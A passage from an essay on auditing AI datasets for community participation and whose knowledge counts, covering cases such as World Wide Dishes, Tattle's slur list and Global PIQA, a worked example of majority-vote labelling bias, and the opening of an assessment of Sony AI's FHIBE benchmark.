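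Four levels are enough to describe participation in datasets. At the first, people only record, label or upload data. At the second, the makers ask people for their opinions but decide alone. At the third, makers and participants share some decisions, and neither can make those without the other. At the fourth, a community owns the dataset and decides what happens to it, including whether anyone else may see it.

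Participation in dataset projects ranges from doing assigned work to owning the project, and Birhane and colleagues describe projects near both ends. ImageNet, a collection of about 14 million labelled pictures, relied on more than 49,000 online workers in 167 countries, who filtered and checked images and had no say in the project. Masakhane, the African language network, had over 400 participants from more than 20 countries working on machine translation. They had no fixed roles, voted on meeting agendas and produced translation benchmarks for 39 African languages. Te Hiku Media is at the ownership end of the range. Māori speakers recorded and annotated 300 hours of their language for it in ten days in 2018.

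People whose recordings a company scraped from a radio station's website are not on any of the four levels. Birhane and colleagues hold that people participate only if they know they are participating.

An auditor can place a dataset by asking five questions:

| Question | Supplying data | Being consulted | Sharing decisions | Owning the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who set the purpose? | The makers | The makers, after asking | Both sides | The community |
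| What changed because of participants? | Only the amount of data | What the makers chose to accept | Anything on the shared list | Anything |
| Who got pay and credit? | Workers, at a set rate | Guests, for their time | Partners, including as authors | The community sets the terms |
| Who can withdraw data or stop a release? | At most, each person for their own data | At most, each person for their own data | Either side can stop a release | The community |
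| Who governs the dataset afterwards? | The makers | The makers | A joint body | The community |

Dates are the best evidence of who set the purpose. If a grant application named the product six months before the makers first met speakers, the makers set it. The auditor can compare early and late drafts of the questionnaire to see what changed, and should also ask for an example of a request the makers turned down and their reason. Payment records and author lists show who was paid and credited. The auditor can easily test the power to withdraw by having a willing speaker ask the makers to delete a clip, then checking whether it is missing from the next release. Copies already downloaded will remain. To assess governance, the auditor needs to know which body can change the licence and when it last met.

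Birhane and colleagues warn that invitations to participate usually miss the worst-off, such as people who read poorly or have no time for meetings. They also offer 17 questions for planning participation, including whether participants could challenge the product's existence and whether they could refuse without harm. They don't intend these as a complete checklist, and an auditor would have to add a threshold to each.

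The five answers will often fall on different levels, so it makes sense to report each one instead of an average. For example, makers may share every decision about labels but keep the sole right to sell the data. A dataset should pass, even if the community doesn't own it, when affected people had a say before the makers fixed its purpose, their views changed something or the makers explained why not, they could refuse without being worse off, and they know who will be accountable for the dataset later.

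### World Wide Dishes

One of the best-documented attempts at community participation is World Wide Dishes, a set of texts and pictures for testing how well AI models represent regional cooking. Hall, Dalal and colleagues (2025) describe how they built it in *The Human Labour of Data Work*. Siobhan Mackenzie Hall, a South African researcher at Oxford, started the project in October 2023. Models learn mostly from web data, which contains little about African food and often lumps different dishes together. One large dataset, for instance, records a single dish called "pottage" for eight African countries that each have their own version.

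The project had three overlapping roles. Contributors described dishes on a web form. Community ambassadors, who came from the regions they covered, recruited contributors, helped them and checked their entries. The core organisers ran the project and also served as ambassadors for their home regions. After a month-long campaign in April 2024, the dataset held 765 dishes from 106 countries, with names in 131 languages and 372 pictures.

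Participants changed how the project collected data. In focus groups before the campaign, they suggested new fields for the form, and Hall and colleagues write that they wouldn't otherwise have known to ask about details such as utensils or the time of day people eat a dish. Ambassadors wanted a site that worked on phones over slow 2G connections, and 62% of contributors used a phone. Testers could read the university's long consent form but not understand it, so the team wrote a short version and linked to the full text. The organisers had planned to use mailing lists and social media, but contributors asked for WhatsApp groups and got them.

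Most of the data collection depended on the ambassadors. Public posts brought in few entries, so the ambassadors wrote to friends and relatives one by one. They held office hours, explained what "cookies" are, and filled in the form for people in the Democratic Republic of the Congo who couldn't get online. One ambassador noticed that the dataset had too few entries from the Hausa, one of Nigeria's largest ethnic groups, and found someone to spread the word among them. Contributors also did hidden work, phoning mothers and grandmothers to ask how to prepare a dish. One entry can therefore depend on the work of a whole family, though only one person, or nobody, is credited.

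*From Fitting Participation to Forging Relationships* (2024) draws on interviews with 18 "participation brokers", people who bring others into AI projects and turn their contributions into inputs for a system. A recurring difficulty is fitting messy contributions into structured data. An audit that asks people about pay should therefore include these brokers.

The contributors to World Wide Dishes were unpaid. Hall and colleagues say they would have preferred to pay them but lacked the money. Some ambassadors limited whom they approached because they were asking friends for free labour. The project encouraged people to contribute by showing them how badly existing AI systems handled their food. In hindsight, Hall and colleagues worry that this may make people feel they must "participate or be excluded". Better data alone won't undo centuries of discrimination.

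The team wanted to release the dataset under a Creative Commons licence, so it deleted contributed pictures whose ownership it couldn't establish. An open licence also means that contributors can't stop a particular company from using the dataset.

Of the five questions, World Wide Dishes does best on what changed. It also does well on credit, because ambassadors became authors and the team thanks contributors by name if they agreed. The organisers set the purpose, though many of them belong to the communities concerned. Participation was also more limited than the number of countries suggests. The project's public leaderboard listed 85 dishes from Algeria by four contributors, and 33 from the Philippines by one. The evidence is partly self-assessment, because ten of the eleven authors helped build the dataset. Readers also learn about the contributors' experiences mostly through the ambassadors,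 so an auditor would want to speak to some contributors directly.

### Tattle's safety datasets

Tattle, a civic technology organisation in India, had money to pay people but still ran into trouble over governance. It works with people who have faced online abuse, or who support those who do, to build datasets that help detect it. For *Can Data Work be Reparative?*, Chandhiramowuli, Wang and Taylor (2026) followed Tattle from April to December 2024 and interviewed 12 contributors and staff. The lead researcher also joined in the work and helped draft Tattle's principles on pay and governance, so the researchers had an unusually close view but were not detached observers.

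The study covers two datasets. One is a list of more than 650 slurs in Hindi, Tamil, Malayalam and Indian English, with notes on how severe each is and whom it targets. Tattle expanded it with four feminist media organisations in weekly online sessions. The other is a set of 2,000 Hindi prompts for testing whether chatbots respond safely. MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks, funded it as a pilot. Twenty-three contributors, including social workers, journalists and psychologists, wrote prompts in six 90-minute online workshops.

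Contributors shaped the definitions as well as the entries. They pointed out that some sexual slurs also demean sex work as a job, and proposed "profession" as a new category of target. In the benchmark, they argued that the hazard "sex-related crimes" should be changed to "sexual violence". Tattle counted talking as a contribution, so that people who were uncomfortable with shared documents could describe cases while others wrote the prompts. To protect contributors, it opened the files only during sessions, and in the benchmark project it offered counselling.

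**Just reward.** Tattle paid benchmark contributors 1,200 rupees an hour (about $13.50), roughly ten times the going rate for such work in India. Fewer people joined than it had budgeted for, so it shared out the leftover money. This added 932 rupees to the 1,800 for each workshop and raised the hourly rate to about 1,820 rupees.

Tattle found no good rule for setting fair pay. Industry advice on pay mostly concerns reaching a minimum or living wage, which is little help to an organisation that regards its contributors as experts. Tattle paid everyone the same rate, but a professor with a permanent post and a freelancer don't need the money equally. One assistant professor described the pay as "like a gift or a prize", while a consultant from an earlier project declined to join because they expected more. Funders also found the approach expensive. Tattle learned that it was unlikely to win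 funding for a larger dataset on these terms, since other firms bid far lower.

Tattle also wanted contributors to help decide what would happen to the data. Social media companies could use the slur list to moderate posts in Indian languages, which they have long neglected. By the end of the study, it was still undecided whether these companies should get the list free, whether contributors should receive royalties if the companies paid, and whether a contributor could forbid a particular use.

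One obstacle was that most contributors didn't want to decide on licensing. Some of the journalists had faced physical violence, and online abuse wasn't their most pressing problem. Others thought licensing was outside their expertise and best left to Tattle. Most of those with a view leaned towards letting the platforms have the data, even for free, if that would protect anyone. One of them called this unfair but said that "not engaging with big tech platforms is not an option". Only one contributor pressed for more independence and control. The group also changed from project to project, so it had no stable membership that could vote.

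Chandhiramowuli and colleagues argue that better data may reduce future harm without making amends for past neglect, because the people harmed still can't hold the platforms to account. They want shared standards that would let those people do so. This seems right about the platforms, but it leaves open what Tattle should do about contributors who would rather spend their time on their other work.

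The case shows why a community's absence from the governing body isn't always a failure. An auditor should find out whether the makers offered the community a share in decisions, explained it in terms that people outside technology could understand, and paid for the time that deciding takes. If they did, a contributor's "you decide" deserves respect. The contributor should also be able to take it back later, because someone who has no view on a licence today may have one when a company makes an offer.

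### What queer communities wanted from audits

As with datasets, the people affected by an audit usually don't decide what it looks for. Dennler, Ovalle and colleagues (2023), in *Bound by the Bounty*, asked queer people what they wanted from the auditing process. They started from the bias bounty, in which a company invites the public to find harmful behaviour in its AI system and scores the entries by its own rules. Twitter ran one in 2021 on the software that cropped users' pictures. Some of the researchers had taken part and felt that the scoring rules missed common harms to queer people.

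The researchers held two three-hour sessions, one online and one in person, around the 2022 FAccT conference, a leading meeting on fairness in AI. Nine teams of roughly three to five people either revised an existing way of grading harms or started over from harms they knew. The researchers then sorted the teams' notes into themes.

Seven teams worried about systems misrepresenting people, for instance by fixing an identity that changes over time. Six raised the risks of taking part, since reporting a harm can out the person who reports it and searching for harms means reading a lot of abuse. Five discussed data collection that excludes queer people. Several wanted a say before anyone builds the system and the power to veto it entirely, which no bounty offers. One team proposed that local youth centres look after the data, with technology companies supplying tools but not making the rules.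 Teams also wanted bounties that people without technical training could join.

Dennler and colleagues conclude that bounties cannot work unless communities own them. That goes further than the counts support, as only two teams discussed who should own and pay for bounties. The participants were also conference attendees, most of whom had institutional backing and were comfortable with technical English. The conclusion rests more on the researchers' own argument that companies have legal and financial reasons not to find harm. That argument is strong, and it also applies to dataset audits. But a community that owns an audit still has to fund it, and outside funders have their own aims.

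An auditor of the speech dataset can take a smaller step right away by showing speakers the draft audit questions before using them. If the villagers say they care about whether the recordings could reach the tax office, the audit should include that question.

### Why taking part may not help

A French poster from May 1968 conjugated the verb "to participate" but replaced the last form with "they profit". Birhane and colleagues quote it as a warning for AI. In *Participation Is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, Sloane, Moss and colleagues examine participation as work, as consultation and as justice. They warn against participation-washing, the use of the language of participation to make a project look more just than it is.

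What is called participation is often just work. Someone who labels images for a few cents does not become a partner by being called a "community member" in a brochure. This labour should be called work and paid for properly, as Sloane and colleagues recommend. *Beyond English-Centric AI* (Radiya-Dixit and Bogen, 2024) describes how AI4Bharat, a university lab, recorded speech in 22 Indian languages. It paid speakers according to the daily wage in their district and let them skip any task they disliked. That is better than nothing, but tying pay to local wages means that speakers from poor districts earn less for the same hour. Fair pay also gives speakers no role beyond supplying data.

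Participation is hard to scale because it depends on particular people and places, while companies want methods that work everywhere. Hall and colleagues acknowledge that their participatory process was slow and hard to scale. Radiya-Dixit and Bogen suggest having language models draft data for native speakers to correct, which is cheaper than starting from nothing but gives the speakers a narrower job. When AI4Bharat tried out its scripted conversations in a rural district, it replaced "hailing a cab" with arranging transport for cattle or grain. Speakers hired only to correct the Hindi in a taxi scene may not get the chance to point out that people in their area don't take taxis.

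Outsiders can also take over what participants build, and Masakhane's open translation data face the same risk as other open data. Birhane and colleagues point to a precedent in British colonial Africa, where officials governed through local chiefs and claimed legitimacy from the chiefs' involvement. That gives an auditor another reason to give little weight to local names on an author list. Licences like Te Hiku's offer some protection against companies, but the Tattle contributors who were willing to give platforms the data for free had considered this risk and accepted it.

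The most serious worry is that participation will replace democratic politics, in which citizens have a right to hold decision-makers to account. Being invited to a company's workshop gives people no such right. Birhane and colleagues conclude that participation run by private organisations can't substitute for law, especially on matters such as policing. An auditor shouldn't treat a successful workshop with trans speakers as permission for police voice identification.

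These arguments show that participation doesn't repair a bad project. They are weaker objections to using participation as an audit criterion, because a dataset can fail it, and asking who could have stopped the release is one way for an audit to catch participation-washing. Neither paper argues for abandoning participation. The 2020 version of *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* ends by calling for a shared database of cases where participation failed, and published audits could supply some of the entries.

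Birhane and colleagues note that the benefits of taking part, such as confidence and new skills, come slowly and are hard to measure. An auditor who counts meetings instead will tend to favour organisations that hold many of them, whether or not participants benefit.

### Scoring a dataset that does not exist

If the villagers listen to the makers' plans and say no, an auditor will have no recordings to examine. Birhane and colleagues, like the Turing team, count refusal as participation, and they mention a study of older people who chose not to take part in testing a technology. A framework that respects refusal therefore needs some way to document it.

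If a village declines to have its data collected, scoring the missing dataset as zero would penalise it for using its right to refuse. Surveys of existing data accidentally do something similar, because a community that refused and one that nobody asked both appear as a blank. Scoring the dataset as a pass is no better, because an organisation that made an insulting offer would get credit for the village's refusal.

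When people refuse a request for their data, there may be no dataset to audit. The auditor then judges the request instead and reports "refused" as a separate finding from "pass", "fail" and "cannot tell". The evidence is the offer, the reply and what each side did next. The organisation that asked has behaved well if it explained its purpose honestly, accepted the answer and didn't look for a way round it. If it went on to scrape the same material from a radio station's archive, the resulting dataset fails on participation.

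People must also be able to refuse without losing a service they need. If a phone company replaces its staff with an automated line and tells villagers that the line will understand only people who record their voices, they can refuse only by giving up the service. The company could keep a human operator for anyone the system doesn't understand. An auditor should check whether people had such an alternative before recording "refused", because answers given under that kind of pressure are weak evidence of what people want.

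Deciding who may refuse is harder. The seventy-year-old may want the dictation app while the village council votes against the recordings. If her consent alone counts, the council's refusal has little effect, since a few willing speakers are enough to teach a system the accent. If the council's vote is binding, she loses a tool that might have helped her, perhaps because of people who don't need it. Under the relational demand, the council has the stronger claim, because the recordings reveal something about everyone who talks as she does. Participatory parity is a reason to check that she had a real chance to argue her case. No general rule seems to settle this, but a refusal that the village can revisit after a year or two does less harm to the losing side than a permanent one. Permitting a narrower use, such as an app that runs on her own phone and sends nothing back, also does less harm.

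The village should also decide whether to publish its refusal, because a public list of communities that keep their recordings private could attract the collectors they turned away. The auditor can report the number of refusals without naming anyone, but only if the organisation kept a record of whom it asked. Without that record, the finding is "cannot tell", even if the organisation insists that the village wasn't interested.

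## Knowledge: whose understanding counts as correct

Even if the village agrees to the recordings, helps to plan them and shares control of the licence, the dataset can still misrepresent the villagers. If transcribers follow the makers' style guide and write everything in the standard language, the transcript of a woman who uses an old coastal verb form will contain a sentence she never said. She took part in the project, but her knowledge of her own language had no effect on what counts as correct in the dataset.

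The philosopher Miranda Fricker calls this kind of harm epistemic injustice, which means wronging someone in their capacity as a knower. In *Algorithmic emergence?*, Emah and Bennett (2025) describe two ways it can happen. People may give someone's word less weight because of who she is, or she may lack shared concepts for explaining what she knows. Their subject is British medicine, where they think people judge evidence mainly by its methods and overlook who chose the questions. Datasets can do both kinds of harm. The transcriber overrides the woman's grammar, and a correction form with no option for dialect gives her no way to explain the mistake.

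### The five demands

Leslie and colleagues make five demands under the knowledge pillar:

- Plural knowledges: communities understand the world in different ways, and their understanding and experience should inform how people collect, process and use data.
- Scrutiny of expert authority: experts should explain their aims and results plainly enough for outsiders to question them. The public has a matching duty to listen and to assess what experts claim.
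- Interdisciplinarity: projects should draw on many academic fields and treat them as equals.
- Strong objectivity: people who produce knowledge should examine the limits of their own standpoint and bring in voices that others have left out.
- Intercultural learning: communities should exchange ideas about the values and purposes behind data projects.

Strong objectivity, a concept from the philosopher Sandra Harding, requires researchers to examine their own standpoint and then seek out people who don't share it, especially those with little power. Harding argues that nobody can keep their background out of their work completely, as the usual view of objectivity requires, and that people with similar backgrounds tend to share blind spots. If every transcriber grew up in the capital, they can check one another's work and still all mistake the old verb form for a slip of the tongue, an error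 that someone from the coast would catch. Leslie and colleagues argue that strong objectivity can produce more objective knowledge than a claim to neutrality does.

*Data Justice in Practice* renames this demand "reflexive and positionally aware objectivity". Its account of the pillar omits intercultural learning, though the questions at the back include it. Intercultural learning is also the hardest demand to audit, because exchanges between communities leave few traces in a dataset. Plural knowledges, expert authority and strong objectivity leave more, since somebody had to decide what the labels mean and whose answer to keep.

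### Taking part without being believed

People often take part in data work as annotators, who attach labels from a list that someone else wrote. *AI's Regimes of Representation* (2023), a study of image generators with people in South Asia, contrasts this with direct discussion, in which community members can describe harms in their own words. Pay can further limit what annotators express. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers on annotation, describes workers in poorer countries who suppress their own judgement and guess what the client wants, because they may not be paid if they guess wrong. A dataset made this way could reflect mainly the client's opinions, even if its annotators come from many countries.

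In *The Case for "Thick Evaluations" of Cultural Representation in AI*, Qadri, Díaz and colleagues (2025) call an evaluation "thin" if it relies on a simplified ideal of good representation that ignores how the people in the pictures would define it. To try to avoid this, they built their measures from workshops in South Asia, where people interpreted AI-generated images of their own cultures.

Local contributors don't guarantee a good result either. BLEnD, a benchmark of everyday cultural knowledge, lets local people write questions about their own lives. Yet *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (Uzor, Lemofouet and colleagues, 2026) found that it includes a question about the main Thanksgiving dish in Northern Nigeria, where people don't celebrate Thanksgiving. The question was probably a template written with another country in mind. Contributors could answer it, but the form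 may not have let them reject it.

### Where a dataset settles what is true

Dataset makers first decide what counts as correct when they define the task. If they ask annotators whether a street in a photograph is safe, they assume that safety is visible in the picture and the same for everyone. Munir and colleagues cite research in which men's perceptions of street safety did not reflect the risks women experience.

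The label set then limits the answers annotators can give. According to the same review, annotators from a region often flag exaggerated pictures of it as harmful, while outsiders may label those pictures "representative". If the form offers only "accurate" and "inaccurate", an annotator cannot report that a picture is a caricature even though every detail is right.

Annotation guidelines tell annotators how to apply labels and handle hard cases. Auditors need these documents and often can't get them. *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (2025) reviewed datasets of arguments rated for quality. The researchers could obtain 84 of the datasets but found guidelines for only 32. After they wrote to the datasets' makers, guidelines for 14 more became public. Increasingly, annotators also check labels that a model has suggested. Munir and colleagues report that people are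 more likely to confirm a plausible suggestion than to make the effort to disagree, so the model's guess can become the official label.

When annotators disagree, dataset makers usually merge their labels. *Perspectives in Play* (2025) describes the most common method, majority voting, which keeps the most frequent label for each item and discards the rest. In a benchmark, the merged labels become the answer key, and a model that gives any other answer is marked wrong.

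### Seven votes to three

Suppose a company wants a benchmark for detecting insults. It hires ten annotators to mark each of 200 comments from a news site as insulting or harmless. Three of the ten come from the coast, where 30% of the country's adults live. The representation ratio for people from the coast is therefore exactly 1, so the group passes that test.

All ten annotators agree on 160 comments. The other 40 contain a nickname for coastal people. The seven inland annotators have always heard the nickname as affectionate and mark all 40 comments harmless. The three coastal annotators have heard it from teachers and landlords who looked down on them, and mark all 40 insulting. The answer key, decided by majority vote, lists them as harmless.

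The company then tests two models. Each gets 152 of the 160 undisputed comments right. On the other 40, Model A always agrees with the inland annotators and Model B with the coastal ones. Their scores depend on the answer key:

| Answer key | Comments scored | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of all ten annotators | 200 | 96% | 76% |
| Seven inland annotators | 200 | 96% | 76% |
| Three coastal annotators | 200 | 76% | 96% |
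| Disputed comments left out | 160 | 95% | 95% |

Model B loses 20 percentage points under the majority key because it agrees with the people the nickname refers to. A customer choosing the best insult filter based on this score would buy Model A, which lets the nickname through every time.

Quality control could make the problem worse. The coastal annotators match the majority on 80% of comments (160 of 200). If the company drops anyone below 85%, it loses all three, and its next dataset will show perfect agreement. Munir and colleagues criticize standard measures of annotator agreement because they too improve when dataset makers remove people who disagree.

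Hiring more annotators doesn't help. If the company drew ten people at random from the whole country for each comment, coastal people would be the majority on about one comment in twenty. With a hundred people per comment, they almost never would.

The example is artificially neat, but researchers have found the same pattern in real data. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) modelled how different demographic groups judge whether content is safe. Most groups had rules that flagged as unsafe some items the majority had labelled safe. Munir and colleagues also describe "jury learning", in which developers choose the mix of people whose judgements a model should predict. Changing the mix altered 14% of decisions about whether content was toxic, so most items probably don't need special treatment.

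### Other ways to handle disagreement

Majority vote works well against random mistakes. If ten annotators each have an 80% chance of labelling an item correctly, and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right about 97% of the time and most of the remaining cases are ties. *Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation* (2026) adds that the method is easy to understand, needs no training data, and has beaten more complex methods in groups of 10 to 20 fairly good annotators. The problem on the coast is that the seven inland annotators share one experience of the nickname, so their judgements are not independent and adding up votes cannot cancel the error.

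Dataset makers can keep and publish every label. Basile, Cabitza and colleagues (2021), in *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing*, recommend moving away from single "gold standard" answers towards methods that keep the annotators' perspectives. The method in *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) groups annotators by how often they agree and trains models on each group's labels separately. In the example, this could separate the coastal annotators from the others without anyone recording where they live, which is useful where recording identity is risky, but it wouldn't show why they differ. Publishing every label also reduces privacy, since neighbours might recognise three coastal annotators in a small file.

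Reporting results by group, as in the table's middle rows, shows the conflict clearly. But it requires some information about the annotators, and three people are too few to represent a whole coast. Munir and colleagues add that age, gender and race are poor substitutes for relevant experience. A coastal annotator who grew up abroad may never have heard the nickname.

Leaving contested items unscored is fair to both models, but in the example it removes every comment on which they differ and takes the nickname out of a benchmark for insults. Makers who choose this option should publish the dropped items. Annotators can also discuss their reasons before anyone settles on a label, though this takes longer. Munir and colleagues report that disagreement over hate speech in conflict zones can reach 71%, and think that discussion among local experts can bring out context that a single label misses.

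A benchmark's answer key should match its stated purpose. If that purpose is to detect insults to coastal people, the coastal labels should be the key. If it is to predict what most readers would notice, the majority's labels are fine, but the benchmark's name and documentation should make that clear.

### Too few people who can judge

For many languages, dataset makers would struggle to find even three annotators. In *The Annotation Scarcity Paradox in Low-Resource NLP Evaluation*, Marivate (2026) argues that developers can build models for languages with little digital data much faster than communities can supply people qualified to judge them. Of Africa's 2,144 languages, at least 150 have some speech recognition, 64 appear in a major benchmark and 20 have a language model built for the region. Marivate does not claim to cover the whole literature, and the evidence comes mainly from Africa.

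A shortage of annotators and experts affects knowledge as well as cost. In early projects, a single annotator sometimes labelled a whole language, so nobody could see whether other speakers would have disagreed. Developers have tried using language models as judges, but these often miss local meanings. Another approach uses statistics to choose the few questions that best separate strong models from weak ones, so that experts check fewer items, but it first needs a fair number of expert judgements, which the least-served languages lack.

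*Building Better* (Ousidhoum, Beloucif and Mohammad, 2024) surveyed 81 people who work on such languages. When asked about limitations, 58% reported unrepresentative data, such as text that reads like a translation, and 25% reported low-quality annotation. More than two-thirds had been denied proper credit for their work at least once. The respondents volunteered, so they may have had more complaints than people who did not take part.

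### Benchmarks written by speakers

The largest attempt to have speakers write the questions is *Global PIQA* (2025), a benchmark of everyday common sense. More than 350 researchers from over 65 countries built it for 141 language varieties. One part has 100 questions in each of 136 varieties, mostly written directly in the language, and each question has one right and one wrong answer. About 60% of these questions refer to local food, customs or other parts of local culture. One group read its questions aloud to parents and grandparents to check that they sounded natural. The other part consists of 103 questions that are meant to be free of local culture, each with four possible answers, translated into 131 varieties.

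Even those questions could not always be translated directly. Urhobo, a Nigerian language, has words for only three colours, so the translator adapted loanwords for blue and yellow. Ekpeye, another Nigerian language, has no terms for north, south, east or west, so two questions were left out of its version. One question depended on the difference between melting and dissolving sugar, which at least 25 of the varieties describe with the same verb. The organisers dropped it and five others from every language. An answer key that ignored this would have marked speakers of those languages wrong because their language uses one verb for both.

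The 2026 results include models such as GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1. Some commercial systems averaged over 90% on both parts. In Ekpeye, the best model scored 33% on the translated questions, where guessing would give 25%. In Lingala, spoken in Central Africa, the best score was 92% on the translated questions and 72% on the local ones. This suggests that models are better at the language than at local knowledge, though the local questions may have been harder. With 100 questions, a score of 72% could also be off by about nine points either way.

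Experts still have some authority over Global PIQA. Its authors are mostly language-technology researchers, and they accept that their questions don't represent whole cultures. The organisers also removed questions that looked trivially easy when machine-translated into English, which gives English speakers some say over which questions are worth asking in Ekpeye.

Uzor and colleagues took a narrower approach with CAB-Igbo, a benchmark on the culture of the Igbo people of southern Nigeria. It has 296 questions on family, festivals, food, funerals, proverbs and etiquette, drawn from community sources and checked by native speakers. The team asked each question in English and Igbo, once with four options and once as an open question that required a short explanation. Some wrong options replace an Igbo idea with a Western one or a general African stereotype.

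The eight models did far better when choosing from options than when writing their own explanations. On the same 59 questions, GPT-4o mini chose the right option 87% of the time but gave a fully correct explanation 2.3% of the time. Gemini 2.0 Flash, the strongest model, scored 97% and 26%. It is nearly two years old, so these scores are a poor guide to current models. The gap between the formats matters more, because it suggests that the options give the answer away. One wrong option for a proverb about sharing among relatives was that portions must be strictly equal to promote "absolute egalitarianism", which is an implausible meaning for a proverb.

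One Igbo-speaking linguist graded all the open answers, and Gemini 2.0 Flash also graded those from the other seven models. The two graders agreed closely on language quality but hardly at all on cultural accuracy, where Gemini gave much higher marks. Uzor and colleagues conclude that automated judges fail on cultural depth, but they accept that they cannot rule out personal bias with only one human grader. The linguist's marks for accuracy and richness were identical for every answer. The team takes this to mean that a wrong answer cannot be rich, but it may also mean that the linguist scored the same thing twice. The team changed or removed questions on which native speakers couldn't agree, so the benchmark leaves out matters that Igbo people still dispute.

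Two other projects support involving speakers. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2026), a study of Icelandic, found that test data made with native speakers was clearly better than unchecked machine translations. *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (2025) describes Samiksha, a test of health chatbots in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam. Civil society groups and community members used their knowledge to help decide what to test and how to score the answers. Researchers then turned these participants' views into instructions for paid workers, and an auditor would want to compare the instructions with the original views.

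### What an auditor can check

*Data Justice in Practice* asks developers how far they value "non-technical, socially-situated knowledge". Few will say that they don't value it, so an auditor can instead ask for a definition, label or guideline that changed because someone without technical training objected. Tattle, for example, could point to the category that contributors added to its slur list. The auditor should also request each annotator's labels, the rule for merging them and a description of who wrote the answer key.

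Who checked the labels also matters. *IKTRACE* (2026) describes software that finds and labels Indigenous knowledge in academic papers. Three experts who work closely with Indigenous communities reviewed a set of its results and judged that 65% were correctly categorised. The project plans to ask communities directly in its next phase, but for now the figure is the experts' estimate of what communities would accept.

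Auditors have standpoints too, and *Whose Knowledge Counts?* (2026), a study with teachers in Hawaiʻi, warns that audits often miss harms when auditors lack the experience to recognise them. For example, some models leave out the ʻokina, the mark for a catch in the throat that Hawaiian treats as a consonant, and an auditor who doesn't read Hawaiian would not notice. Makers and auditors could each publish a short statement about their backgrounds, as the Turing team did in its guide, though this is easy to write and proves little by itself. *Label from Somewhere* (2026) applies the idea to annotators, who would reflect on how their own position shapes each judgement instead of trying to sound neutral.

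A dataset should pass if people with first-hand knowledge could change its definitions before labelling began, and if the makers either kept the separate labels or disclosed where labellers consistently disagreed. It should fail if the makers merged the labels despite such disagreement and presented the result as fact. If only the merged labels survive, the answer is "cannot tell".

### The objection that some labels are simply wrong

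A critic might argue that the knowledge pillar leads to relativism, the view that no judgement is more correct than any other:

1. The pillar requires respect for every community's way of understanding the world.
2. Respecting an understanding means never marking it wrong.
3. Some labels are simply wrong. A transcriber who writes "goat" when the speaker said "boat" has made a mistake, whatever her background.
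4. So the pillar forbids corrections that any usable dataset needs.

The premise about goats and boats is true. The first claim is a fair reading of the pillar, but the second is false. A court respects a witness by hearing her evidence and testing it, and may still decide that she is mistaken. Leslie and colleagues ask that different understandings inform data work, but they also expect the public to assess experts' claims critically, which would make no sense if every claim were equally good. Strong objectivity also requires that there be something to get right, because a blind spot is a failure to see something that is there.

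That answers the objection as stated, but a harder case would be three annotators from a small religious minority who mark every post announcing a gay couple's engagement as offensive. Like the coastal annotators, they are sincere, consistent and outvoted, and they may face discrimination themselves. Strong objectivity gives the makers a reason to listen to them but doesn't let them decide the labels. Leslie and colleagues offer no rule for distinguishing the two cases.

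One sensible rule is to give most weight to people reporting on their own experience. The coastal annotators know what it is like to be called by the nickname. The religious annotators are judging other people's lives, so their labels are good evidence only of what offends them. But first-hand experience can mislead, as when a patient feels well and a scan shows a tumour.

### Where the criterion fits badly

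In mathematics, a panel's votes don't affect whether an answer is right. If seven of ten annotators accept a faulty proof, it is still faulty, and a proof-checking program will reject it whoever wrote it. Keeping all ten labels might help a researcher study common mistakes but would make a bad answer key. The knowledge criterion applies only to the questions, because someone chose their topics and language, and translation can change a question's meaning.

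Similarly, a thermometer that reads two degrees too high needs calibration, not a wider range of perspectives. But Ciston (2025), in a guide to working critically with datasets, points out that sensing involves interpretation, because someone chose what to measure and with what equipment. An infrared camera, for example, records the heat of a face but not the colour of its eyes.

Medical images fall somewhere between objective and subjective labelling. Munir and colleagues cite a finding that supposedly reliable medical datasets contained hospital logos, which models can use as a shortcut to a diagnosis. This is an ordinary error that anyone could find by looking carefully, whereas whether a patient's pain is "mild" is a matter of judgement. Basile and colleagues would keep separate judgements even for some tasks usually considered objective, which seems reasonable where competent specialists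 read the same scan differently.

For data like these, an auditor should judge each decision separately and write "does not apply" beside the measurements themselves, without counting that as a pass. A storm-warning dataset may accurately record the water level in the main harbour, while the local fishermen keep their boats in an inlet that floods an hour earlier. The fishermen could have told the dataset's makers where to put the gauge.

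## One dataset judged by all four criteria

The Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark, or FHIBE, is a good dataset to judge by all four criteria because its makers tried to follow ethicists' advice on collecting data. Sony AI, a research division of Sony, released it in 2025 with a paper in *Nature*. It contains 10,318 photographs of 1,981 people, and developers use it to test whether computer vision (software that interprets images) works equally well for different groups. In AIhub's *Interview with Alice Xiang* (2025), Xiang, who led the project, explains that developers checking their models for bias often had to rely on public datasets whose makers had not paid the people shown or obtained their proper consent.

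The non-profit organisation LAION built LAION-5B in 2022 by scraping 5.85 billion pictures and their captions from the web, and developers use it to train models.

### The documents and the scale

The main evidence on FHIBE comes from two people who helped build it. Hutiri and Hoag (2025), in *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet*, answer standard questions about how Sony made the dataset. Hutiri and Hoag's *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Crowdwork Sheet* (2025) does the same for the labelling. An auditor can score each criterion from 0 to 3:

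- 3 means that the dataset meets the criterion and someone other than its makers has confirmed the main evidence.
- 2 means that it mostly meets the criterion, with a gap the auditor can name or only on the makers' word.
- 1 means that the makers took a real step but the dataset still falls short.
- 0 means that the evidence shows no real step.

A score of 2 or 3 is a pass. Auditors can still answer "cannot tell", which has no score. The scores only summarize the written reasons, and two careful auditors could easily differ by a point.

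### FHIBE

**Access** concerns whether the people in the photographs, and others near them, can get the data and benefit from them. The dataset is free, but Sony AI's *Data Card* gives its compressed size as 182.5 gigabytes, which would take about 40 hours to download over a steady ten-megabit connection. Under Sony AI's *Website Terms of Use* (2026), dated 8 October, people can now get FHIBE only through Mozilla Data Collective, a data-sharing platform. Sony ended all earlier licences and told holders to delete their copies.

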